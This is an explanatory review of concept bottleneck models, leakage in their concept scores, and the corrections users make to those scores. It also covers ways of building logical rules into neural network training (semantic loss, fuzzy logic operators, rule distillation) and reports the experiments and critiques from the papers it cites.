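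Descriptions are least useful when similar classes share them. On a dataset of car models, features written by GPT-3 lowered CLIP's accuracy from 58.5% to 57.1%, and Roth and colleagues suspect that different BMWs had received the same generic description. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) instead asks for features that distinguish a class from its closest neighbours. Dictionaries offer little help here because Wiktionary has no entry for most car and aircraft models.

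Scientific names are harder for CLIP, which identified only 3% of iNaturalist pictures from them. Replacing each name with visual words chosen using a few labelled pictures raised its accuracy to 7.25%. Gare and colleagues took those words from a general list of about 600, which has many words for describing people and few that a naturalist would use.

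## Networks that must name human concepts before they decide

When CLIP compares a photograph with "hen, which has a beak", the match can depend mostly on the word "hen". A concept bottleneck model instead predicts properties that people have names for, such as "black wing" or "cone-shaped bill", and then chooses the class from those predictions alone. If this works as intended, the properties explain the model's choice, and someone who spots a wrong one can correct it and get a new answer.

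Researchers had built such classifiers for faces and animals by 2009, but networks trained to predict labels directly from images soon overtook them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They took an ordinary network, gave one layer exactly one unit per concept, and trained each unit to predict its concept.

### Three ways to train the two halves

Let $g$ be the half of the network that turns an image $x$ into concept scores, and $f$ the half that turns those scores into an answer, so that $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. Every training image has concept labels $c$ as well as a class label $y$. With $L_C$ for the error on the concepts and $L_Y$ for the error on the answer, the options are:

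| Training | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Independent | $\sum L_C(g(x), c)$ for $g$, and separately $\sum L_Y(f(c), y)$ for $f$ |
| Sequential | $\sum L_C(g(x), c)$ for $g$, then $\sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$ for $f$ with $g$ fixed |
| Joint | $\sum \big[ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c) \big]$ for both at once |

With independent training, $f$ learns from the true concepts but receives $g$'s imperfect predictions when the model is in use. Sequential training lets $f$ adjust to $g$'s errors. In joint training, $g$ is also trained to reduce the error on the answer, so the concept scores can drift away from the concepts if that improves the answer. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network.

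Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI). The model identifies ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses them to grade severity on a four-step scale. The other used the CUB bird images, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and bill shape. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet.

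| Training | Knees: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network, concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The network in the bottom row learned to predict the concepts alongside the answer, but it did not have to compute its answer from them. It was the best model on birds, and on knees it achieved about 70% of the bottleneck's improvement. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from the extra labels, while the bottleneck makes it possible to correct the model.

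### Correcting one bird

Suppose a photograph shows a male red-winged blackbird with very little of its red patch visible. The model gives "black wing" a score of 0.9 and "red wing" a score of 0.2, and $f$ is a single layer with these weights:

| | Black wing | Red wing |
|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 1 | 4 |
| Brewer's blackbird | 3 | −3 |

The red-winged blackbird scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and Brewer's blackbird scores 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, so the softmax gives Brewer's blackbird a probability of 0.60. A birdwatcher notices the edge of the patch and sets "red wing" to 1. The scores change to 4.9 and −0.3, and the model now gives the red-winged blackbird a probability of 0.99 without any retraining.

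In the sequential and joint bird models, $f$ receives raw scores, before the sigmoid function converts them into probabilities. No finite raw score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

A program supplied the corrections from the recorded labels, so no human users took part. On the knee X-rays, correcting two signs cut the typical error from over 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once every concept was correct, because its $f$ had learned from true concepts. But a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ on the same task got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, because its scores no longer matched the concepts they were named after closely enough.

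### Learning curves on knees and birds

Koh and colleagues also retrained the models on smaller samples. On the knee task, the sequential model trained on about 25% of the data performed as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. On the bird task, the joint model and the ordinary network were the most accurate at every sample size, and the joint model was slightly ahead of the ordinary network only on the small samples.

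The knee result is a fourfold saving in X-rays, but the curves don't count the concept labels. The full training set has 21,340 X-rays, each with one grade. A quarter of it has about 5,300 X-rays, each with one grade and ten signs, or roughly 58,700 labels in total. The bottleneck thus used a quarter of the images but 2.75 times as many labels. Ignoring the effort of obtaining images, it saves work only if reading one sign takes less than about 0.3 times the effort of assigning a grade. Koh and colleagues reasonably point out that images are often the expensive part in medicine, and that a doctor already looking at an X-ray can add notes with little extra effort.

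The knee task also suits the method unusually well because radiologists use these same signs to decide the grade, so the concepts nearly define the answer. The radiologists looked for most of the signs only in participants who had reached a certain grade in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. A bone spur label above zero is therefore also evidence about the participant's grades.

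For birds, by contrast, Koh and colleagues gave all pictures of a species the same concept labels. The knowledge could in principle be a table of 200 species by 112 concepts, or 22,400 entries, filled in from a field guide. But they derived the table by majority vote from crowdworkers' annotations of 312 attributes in each of 11,788 pictures, about 3.7 million judgements. The vote also erases differences within a species. If most pictures of red-winged blackbirds show males, the streaky brown females get the label "red wing" too.

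A formula in the same paper indicates when concepts should save examples. It covers linear regression with independent training, in the limit of very many examples. With $k$ concepts, $d$ input numbers, and $r$ for the noise variance in the concept labels divided by that in the answers, it compares how far each model's error lies above the best achievable:

$$\frac{\text{excess error with the bottleneck}}{\text{excess error without it}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

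With ten concepts and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is at most 0.1 if the answers are ten times as noisy as the concepts, and at most about 0.5 if both are equally noisy. So the bottleneck should help most when people can label a few concepts more reliably than the answer.

Naming concepts first helped more with bird pictures when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scene for training and swapped the scenes for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the pictures wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the bottleneck was trained on examples of it against many backgrounds.

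### Letting a language model write the concepts

Because concept labels are expensive, researchers have automated the labelling. A language model lists visible features for every class, much as GPT-3 did for Menon and Vondrick. An image-text model such as CLIP, instead of a human annotator, then scores each feature in each picture. The feature descriptions omit the class name so that it cannot inflate the scores. A layer trained on ordinary class labels then learns how much each feature counts towards each class.

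In several well-known versions, though, the concepts hardly matter. If $z$ is the vector of features from the pretrained network, these models compute

$$\hat{y} = W_F\, W_c\, z + b$$

where $W_c$ turns features into concept scores and $W_F$ turns concept scores into classes. Two matrices in a row amount to a single matrix, so the model can behave exactly like a linear probe on $z$. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and in another test with terms from Roman law. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, both models still got more than 85% right.

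Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how this happens. Suppose $W_c$ contains $k$ random concepts, $z$ has $d$ numbers, and $w$ holds the weights of any linear classifier on $z$. A classifier that sees only the random concept scores can imitate it with an expected squared error of

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \;\text{ for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \;\text{ for } k \ge d$$

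where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The reason is the same as for solving equations: 512 independent measurements of 512 unknown numbers determine all of them. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 reduce it to zero. High accuracy with a long concept list is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting how many concepts each decision may use. They measure this with the "number of effective concepts", the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class, and compare models at a value of five. A few good concepts can still identify a class, but a few random ones are not enough to reconstruct the features. Five reasons are also few enough for a person to read. At this setting, their model beat earlier ones by 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points across five datasets.

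That model also differs in getting its concept labels from an object detector, which searches each training picture for the listed features and draws a box around each one it finds. This removes features that nobody could see, such as "loud music", which had appeared in an earlier model's list. But the detector looks only for features on the list of the picture's true class. If only the red-winged blackbird's list includes "red shoulder patch", the training labels will mark that feature as present only in pictures of that species. The network can then predict the concept by recognising the species from any clue, and a limit of five concepts does not prevent this. A good test would be to give each class the list of another class, as Roth and colleagues did with descriptions.

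To fix this, Tapli and colleagues insert a nonlinear step before the concept scores so that the matrices no longer merge, and they report that the choice of concepts then affects accuracy. The fix may weaken as the list of concepts grows, because their new layers are trained to reproduce the image-text model's scores, which are linear in that model's features. A network that reproduced enough of those scores perfectly would again pass on all the information in those features.

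### Scores that contain more than the concept

Human-labelled concepts can have this problem too, even in a nonlinear network. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, which made both concepts false for every picture, so a model that relied on them would do no better than guessing and be right half the time. They first trained the part of the model that predicts the concepts, without any information about odd and even, and then trained the part that gives the answer on the concept scores. The model was still right 69% of the time.

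This is leakage, in which information about the answer passes through the concept scores without being part of the concepts' meaning. The score for "4" depends on how far a picture lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 that resembles a 4 might score 0.02 and a round 0 might score 0.0001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the answer half can use the difference to separate the odd 9 from the even 0. In the experiment, the two concept scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures varied most. That position alone was enough to predict odd or even correctly 86% of the time.

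Leakage can also make up for a concept that is missing from the list. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Success was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knowing the true values of the two concepts gives an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

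This last figure is itself a simple measure of leakage: try to predict one concept from the score of another that has nothing to do with it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a more general definition. If $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces one's uncertainty about $B$, then leakage about the answer $Y$ means

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

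In words, the model's score for a concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does.

### Rounding the scores, and relating the concepts

The obvious fix is to round each concept score to yes or no. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a similar odd-or-even test, giving the part of the network that predicts the answer either graded or rounded scores. Accuracy was 67.3% with graded scores and 50.5% with rounded ones, and the lower figure is what we should expect when the concepts are useless. But rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as whether a wing is red. It does not fully solve the problem either, because Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can describe the digits better than one might expect.

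Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, keeps yes-or-no concepts but adds information about which ones occur together. The model learns a set of typical profiles, such as "black all over", and estimates how likely each profile is for a given picture. When a user confirms some concepts, it updates the weight $\pi_k$ of each profile by Bayes' rule:

$$\pi_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\pi_k\, L_k}{\sum_l \pi_l\, L_l}$$

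where $L_k$ is the probability of the confirmed concepts under profile $k$. Say the model gives "black all over" a weight of 0.6 and "black with a red patch" a weight of 0.4, and a red wing has a probability of 0.05 under one and 0.9 under the other. If the user confirms a red wing, the weights become 0.08 and 0.92, and the other concepts shift accordingly. In an ordinary bottleneck, the correction would have changed only "red wing".

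The profiles in Park's model do not follow biological classification. On CUB, one profile covers a crow, a cowbird, a grackle and two blackbirds, which all look uniformly black. The model reached 72.4% accuracy before any correction, against 67.3% for an ordinary bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts. After five corrections, Park's model reached 96.9% and the ordinary bottleneck 76.8%. However, the "true" values in these corrections come from the species-level table. Five entries from the correct species' row reveal more about the species than five observations of a single photograph, which might show a brown female of a species the table lists as black.

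### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training loss, which rewards a score for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding anything else. A score labelled "red wing" could in theory encode the entire photograph, as long as it still showed whether the wing was red.

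They add the missing penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, it amounts to the squared distance between each score $z_j$ and a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{extra}} = \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = +3 \text{ if concept } j \text{ is present, } -3 \text{ if not}$$

All pictures with a red wing then get nearly the same score, so the score can carry little other information. Almudévar and colleagues measure what remains by training one classifier to guess an unlisted property from the true concepts, and another to guess it from the true concepts plus the model's scores. They define leakage as the drop in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second, as a share of the total.

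Their clearest result comes from MPI3D, a set of pictures of a robot arm holding objects. The model had to name the object's shape, but the concepts described other properties, such as its colour and size. An ordinary concept bottleneck model nevertheless named the shape correctly 99.9% of the time. With the strictest penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, and measured leakage about the arm's horizontal position fell from 28% to zero. Most of the ordinary bottleneck's accuracy therefore came from information its concepts did not describe.

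The effect on birds was much smaller. The strictest penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%, and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The ordinary bottleneck's leakage, 3.8%, was no lower than that of a network trained without concepts.

### Where accuracy on the birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues examined the bird benchmark itself in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026). They trained classifiers only on the concepts that annotators had marked in each picture, without access to the image. The best one identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used bottleneck models exceed 70%. Some of this gap is harmless, because a single crowdworker labelled each picture, sometimes wrongly, and an image can show shades of colour that a yes-or-no label loses. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as a rough reference point rather than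 a ceiling.

To find the source of the rest, they restricted how much of the picture each concept score could draw on. They trained only on concepts and then measured how well a linear layer could identify the species from the scores:

| Each score depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
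| Patches 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

A small patch is enough to show a wing's colour, so a model that relied on the wings should not lose 29 points of species accuracy when it is limited to patches of 33 pixels. Part of the loss may have other causes, because shapes and patterns need more space and the patch-based network differs from the other one in other ways. But concept accuracy fell by only about five points. When Saralajew and colleagues also trained the 33-pixel model on the species, the accuracy of species predictions from the concept scores rose to 55%, while the scores' accuracy on the concepts themselves dropped to 71%.

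Species-level labels encourage a model to recognise the species and then predict the features listed for it. These labels agree with the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time, yet models match the labels about 95% of the time. They must therefore predict features typical of the species even where the annotator saw none, and recognising the species is the easiest way to do that. The small patches showed where the evidence came from. With species-level labels, the strongest evidence lay near the correct part in 80% of cases for head concepts but only 18% for body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict the colour of the body. With labels for individual pictures, it lay near the correct part in 59% of cases for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

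Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the relevant body part in images given to a concept embedding model, a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector and shows the user a single score for it. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, about twice as much as when a random area was blurred. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user would have seen the answer change while the stated reasons stayed almost the same, so the explanation was readable but not faithful. This failure differs from the wrong concepts that a fixed rule can permit, because here $f$ can learn whatever the scores contain.

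### The case for letting information through

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage occurs but disputes that it is always bad. In practice, concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a strict bottleneck cannot reliably recognise reptiles, and users may abandon it for a more accurate model that offers no explanations. Letting the missing information through in a controlled way may be better.

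The position paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $R$ be the part of the model's internal representation that corrections leave alone. Sufficiency requires that $R$ hold everything in the image that bears on the answer and that the concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localisation requires that what a concept reveals about the answer be stored in the part of the network that a correction changes. Otherwise, a user could correct "red wing" while another unit still carried the old value. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, $L_{\text{int}}$, which is the error on the answer after every concept is set to its true value.

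The main test used a hybrid model with only 22 bird concepts and 500 additional unconstrained units. It correctly identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck with the same 22 concepts. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well (AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939), and the hybrid model remained more accurate on average as the number of corrections grew.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which units the models relied on by listing the five with the largest weights for each species. On average, the strict bottleneck and the hybrid trained with the extra loss shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two strict bottlenecks from different training runs. A hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

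This suggests that the hybrid model uses the named concepts sensibly. It does not show how much of a decision they explain, because 500 small weights can easily outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's 26-point lead over the strict model must come largely from information that the concepts do not name and the explanation leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with the same short list would explain no more and be far less accurate.

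### Corrections that do harm on the way

The defence of leakage also depends on corrections being safe. In an October 2026 reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, point out a gap in the argument. $L_{\text{int}}$ concerns only the state in which every concept is correct, but a user with a list of hundreds of concepts will check a few and stop.

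They prove that the two conditions cannot guarantee safety. For any error rate $p$ below one half and any positive number $n$, they construct a case in which the concept is wrong with probability $p$, localisation holds exactly, and correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least $np$. Sufficiency fails only by $-p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which shrinks to zero along with $p$. At $p = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, sufficiency fails by only about 0.06, but the correction adds at least 10 to the expected squared error. The harm arises because $f$ has learned to combine the predicted concept, mistakes included, with the free units. Correcting the concept leaves the free units unchanged, which can produce a combination that $f$ handles badly.

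The proof shows only that such cases exist, so Verghese and colleagues also tested how common they are in real models. They drew up 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With it, correcting all 50 lowered the loss by 0.0019, consistent with Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss rose above its starting value at some point. The worst increase averaged 0.0054, nearly three times the eventual benefit. Corrections tended to do more harm when the list revealed less about the species.

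Their remedy penalises every step that makes things worse. During training, the program picks a random set of corrections, adds one more, and charges the model for any rise in the loss:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \max\big(0,\; L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}\big)$$

Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%, and the largest increase shrank to 0.0004. But in 51.4% of the orders, the model was still slightly worse at some point than it was with no corrections.

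## Logical rules as penalties during training

A concept bottleneck model has to learn from examples how its concepts relate to the classes, though people often know part of this already. A birdwatcher, for example, knows that a bird with a red shoulder patch is not a gull. But gradient descent can't use a rule that is simply true or false. If a small change in the weights leaves the rule broken, its truth value stays at zero, so there is no gradient to follow. The rule first has to become a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's outputs.

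### The probability that a rule holds

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use the probability that the outputs satisfy the rule. They treat each output $p_i$ as the chance that statement $X_i$ is true, independently of the other statements. For a rule $\alpha$, they add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false that satisfy it, and take minus the logarithm:

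$$L_s(\alpha, p) = -\log \sum_{x \text{ satisfies } \alpha}\; \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

This is the semantic loss. In the earlier example, with 0.9 for "red shoulder patch" and 0.6 for "gull", the rule about gulls holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is 0.78.

Classifiers also obey a simpler rule, that exactly one class is true. If three outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, three combinations satisfy it:

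| Only true class | Probability |
|---|---|
| First | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Second | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Third | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |

The sum is 0.572 and the loss is 0.56. A small increase in the first output raises the sum by 0.29 times the increase, while a small increase in the second or third lowers it by 0.56 or 0.48 times the increase. Gradient descent therefore raises the 0.8 and lowers the other two outputs, which strengthens the network's current best guess. This happens even if the picture belongs to the second class, because the loss doesn't use the label.

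Xu and colleagues derive the formula from a list of requirements. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss than a looser one, so two ways of writing the same rule must have the same loss. They prove that only this formula, up to a constant factor, meets all the requirements.

### Few labels, many unlabelled pictures

The semantic loss enters training with a weight $w$ and needs no labels, so Xu and colleagues kept the labels of 100 or 1,000 MNIST digits and used the rest of the training images without labels. They compared their method with several others of the time:

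| Method | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 78.46% | 94.26% |
| Self-training | 72.55% | 87.43% |
| Entropy penalty | 96.27% | 98.32% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 97.67% | 98.64% |
| Semantic loss | 98.38% | 98.78% |
| Ladder network | 98.94% | 99.16% |

Self-training uses the network's own answer as a label whenever the network gives that answer a probability above 95%. Virtual adversarial training trains the network to give the same answer after a small change to the picture, chosen to disrupt that answer. A ladder network also learns to remove noise from its own features.

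On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the semantic loss raised accuracy with 4,000 labels from 77.13% to 81.79%, compared with a rise from 76.67% to 79.60% for the ladder network. Xu and colleagues ran their own method only once on this dataset and mention that a newer version of virtual adversarial training was about five points ahead.

The improvement on MNIST is very large, but little of it seems to come from the logic. The entropy penalty, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is low when the network puts nearly all its probability on one class, and it involves no logical formula. With 100 labels it accounts for 17.8 of the 19.9 points that the semantic loss gained. The rule adds almost nothing because a softmax layer already forces the class probabilities to sum to one. Most of the benefit comes from using unlabelled images and training the network to put most of its probability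 on one class.

The count of 100 labels also excludes the 10,000 labelled images that Xu and colleagues set aside to choose $w$. Someone with only 100 labels could not tune $w$ this way, although a value of 0.005 was the best or nearly the best in all the paper's classification tests and might work elsewhere.

When all the training labels were used, adding the semantic loss changed accuracy from 99.34% to 99.36% on MNIST and from 90.96% to 90.92% on CIFAR-10. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly already satisfies the rule on them, so the penalty is close to zero.

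### Rules about paths and rankings

A rule can help more when the answer has many parts. In one test, the network received a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing and had to mark the shortest path between two points. It had 24 yes-or-no outputs, one per connection, and the rule required the marked connections to form a path between the two points. In another test, the network had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi. It had 16 yes-or-no outputs, one for each pairing of item and position, and only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations are valid rankings.

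Adding up the probabilities of every valid combination one by one soon becomes impractical, so Xu and colleagues convert the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. In this circuit, no two alternatives at an "or" can both be true, and the parts of an "and" share no statements. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition then gives the exact probability in one pass. The circuit is hard to build for some rules.

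| | Whole answer right | Single outputs right | Rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths, ordinary training | 5.62% | 85.91% | 6.99% |
| Paths, semantic loss | 28.51% | 83.14% | 69.89% |
| Rankings, ordinary training | 1.01% | 75.78% | 2.72% |
| Rankings, semantic loss | 13.59% | 72.43% | 55.28% |

All the training examples in this experiment had labels, so the improvement did not depend on unlabelled data. The ordinary network marked 86% of connections correctly, but if its errors were independent, it would get all 24 right only about 3% of the time. The rule specifies which marks have to agree. This is better evidence for the value of a rule than the digit experiment, because making the network more confident would not by itself join the marks into a path. However, the rule does not constrain the path's length, and only about two in five of the valid paths were correct.

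### Truth values between 0 and 1

Fuzzy logic avoids the sum over combinations. It lets a statement be partly true, with any value from 0 to 1, and replaces each connective with simple arithmetic. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), which describes a widely used framework of this kind, recommends these definitions:

$$\neg a = 1 - a, \quad a \wedge b = ab, \quad a \vee b = a + b - ab, \quad a \to b = 1 - a + ab$$

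"For all" becomes a soft minimum over the examples, $1 - \big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - a_i)^p\big)^{1/p}$, where $a_i$ is the rule's truth value on example $i$ and a larger $p$ gives more weight to the worst violations. Training raises the combined truth value of all the rules, including the labels, which are written as rules such as "this picture is a nine".

The price is that the result depends on the choice of arithmetic. Two common definitions of "implies" both start from $ab$ as the meaning of "and". The Reichenbach implication reads "$a$ implies $c$" as "not $a$, or $c$", which gives $1 - a + ac$. The Goguen implication is 1 if $a \le c$ and $c/a$ otherwise. The next table applies them to the rule "if red shoulder patch, then not a gull", so $c$ is one minus the probability of "gull". The slopes show how fast the rule's truth value rises as the network lowers its probability for the patch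 or for the gull:

| Patch, gull | Reichenbach: truth | Slope for patch, gull | Goguen: truth | Slope for patch, gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.49, 1.11 |
| 0.10, 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.95, 0.10 | 0.50 | 5, 10 |
| 0.49, 0.50 | 0.755 | 0.50, 0.49 | 1 | 0, 0 |

In the first row, the two definitions nearly agree. The second picture almost certainly shows a gull, so the sensible correction is to lower the probability of the patch from 0.10 to zero. The Reichenbach implication mainly does this. Under the Goguen implication, the rule's truth value changes ten times as fast as the probability, and the gradient mostly lowers "gull", which is the wrong direction. In the third row, the network is unsure about both statements and could still learn something, but the Goguen implication counts the rule as fully satisfied and gives no gradient. Implications of this family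 have zero slope whenever $a \le c$, which is true of at least half of all possible pairs of values according to *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020).

The product operators also fail when two statements both have a truth value of 0, because the gradient of their conjunction $ab$ is then zero and training cannot correct it. *Logic Tensor Networks* recommends replacing each value $a$ in an "and" with $(1-\epsilon)a + \epsilon$, which keeps it slightly above zero.

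van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, describe a subtler problem with the Reichenbach implication and the rule "ravens are black". A network that starts with 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could end up with 0.3 and 1. It became certain of the colour because it thought the bird was a raven, and meanwhile it stopped thinking so.

They also measured how changing only the definition of "implies" affects accuracy. They kept the labels of 1% of the MNIST digits and added true rules such as "if two pictures show the same digit and one is a zero, the other is a zero". Training on the labels alone gave 95.2% accuracy. Adding the rules raised this to 96.3% with the Reichenbach definition, but lowered it to 93.6% with the Goguen definition and 90.5% with the Gödel definition. With the Goguen definition, 99% of the total gradient went to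 the rules' conclusions, and almost none of that was in the right direction. Most pairs of digits don't match, so when a rule fails, the error is usually in its "if" part.

Their best result, 98.0%, came from combining more rules with a mixture of operators that no longer obey the usual laws of logic. This complicates the claim about interpretability, because the network was trained on a function that only resembles the formula a person can read.

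The way a rule is written can also matter. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one class is true", with $\min(a+b, 1)$ for "or", and got no useful signal from either. One natural way to write the rule is that at least one class is true and that, in every pair, at least one class is false. If the outputs sum to one, each of these parts has a truth value of exactly 1, even when the network gives each of three classes a probability of 1/3. The semantic loss for those same outputs is 0.81.

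Work on these frameworks continues, partly because they handle statements about many objects at once. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) extends Logic Tensor Networks to sequences and graphs. Its running example is a video in which a handwritten digit gradually appears, and the rule is that a digit complete in one frame must also be complete in the next.

### A teacher that knows about "but"

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, use the rules to correct the network's answers and train it to imitate the corrected version, rather than adding a penalty for broken rules. Their best-known rule, for film reviews, is that the sentiment of a sentence of the form "A but B" should match that of B.

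The corrected version, which they call the teacher, multiplies the network's probability for each answer $y$ by a factor that shrinks as the answer fits the rule less well:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\; e^{-C\lambda\,(1 - r(x,y))}$$

Here $r$ is the rule's truth value if the answer is $y$, $\lambda$ is the confidence in the rule, and $C$ sets the overall strength. Take the sentence "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", and suppose the network gives the whole sentence a 0.4 probability of being positive and the part after "but" a 0.9 probability. The simplest choice for $r$ is the network's probability of $y$ for the part after "but", which is 0.9 for "positive" and 0.1 for "negative". With $C = 6$ and $\lambda = 1$, the teacher's probability of "positive" is 0.99. Hu and colleagues used an averaging version of "and", which changes the two truth values to 0.95 and 0.55 and the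 teacher's probability to 0.88.

The network itself, the student, then learns from both the label and the teacher:

$$L = (1 - \pi)\,\ell(\text{label},\, p) + \pi\,\ell(q,\, p)$$

The share $\pi$ starts near zero and grows during training, because the teacher is built from the student and predicts just as poorly at first. After training, one can use either the teacher or the student. The student works without the rule, which its weights are supposed to encode.

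On SST2, a standard set of film-review sentences, Hu and colleagues reported accuracy of 87.2% for the ordinary network, 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. They also expected rules to help more when there were fewer labels. The teacher's lead over the ordinary network was 2.6 points with 5% of the training sentences, 2.3 with 10%, 2.0 with 30% and 2.1 with all of them, a slight trend at most. Even the smallest set had about 350 labelled sentences, plus labels for the phrases inside them.

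### The same experiment, a hundred times

Only about 210 of the 1,821 test sentences have the form "A but B", and the training set is small enough for luck to matter. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, trained the ordinary network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%, a wider gap than the improvement that Hu and colleagues had reported. Krishna and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with the published code, again with 100 seeds:

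| Method | Reported in 2016 | Average of 100 runs | Average on "A but B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Trained with the teacher | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Ordinary network, rule applied afterwards | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

Training with the teacher made almost no difference, although it had looked like the main contribution. The student learned very little of the rule, but applying the rule to the output of a trained network still raised accuracy by 1.07 points overall and by 9.31 points on the sentences the rule covers. Most of the improvement therefore came from this last step, which requires no change to the training.

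Krishna and colleagues also replaced the network's fixed word vectors with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. It had learned from a large amount of ordinary text, without any rule about "but". This time all the networks trained on whole sentences only, without labels for phrases:

| Method | All sentences | "A but B" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.98% | 78.69% |
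| Ordinary network, rule applied afterwards | 86.54% | 83.40% |
| ELMo | 88.89% | 86.51% |
| ELMo, rule applied afterwards | 88.96% | 87.20% |

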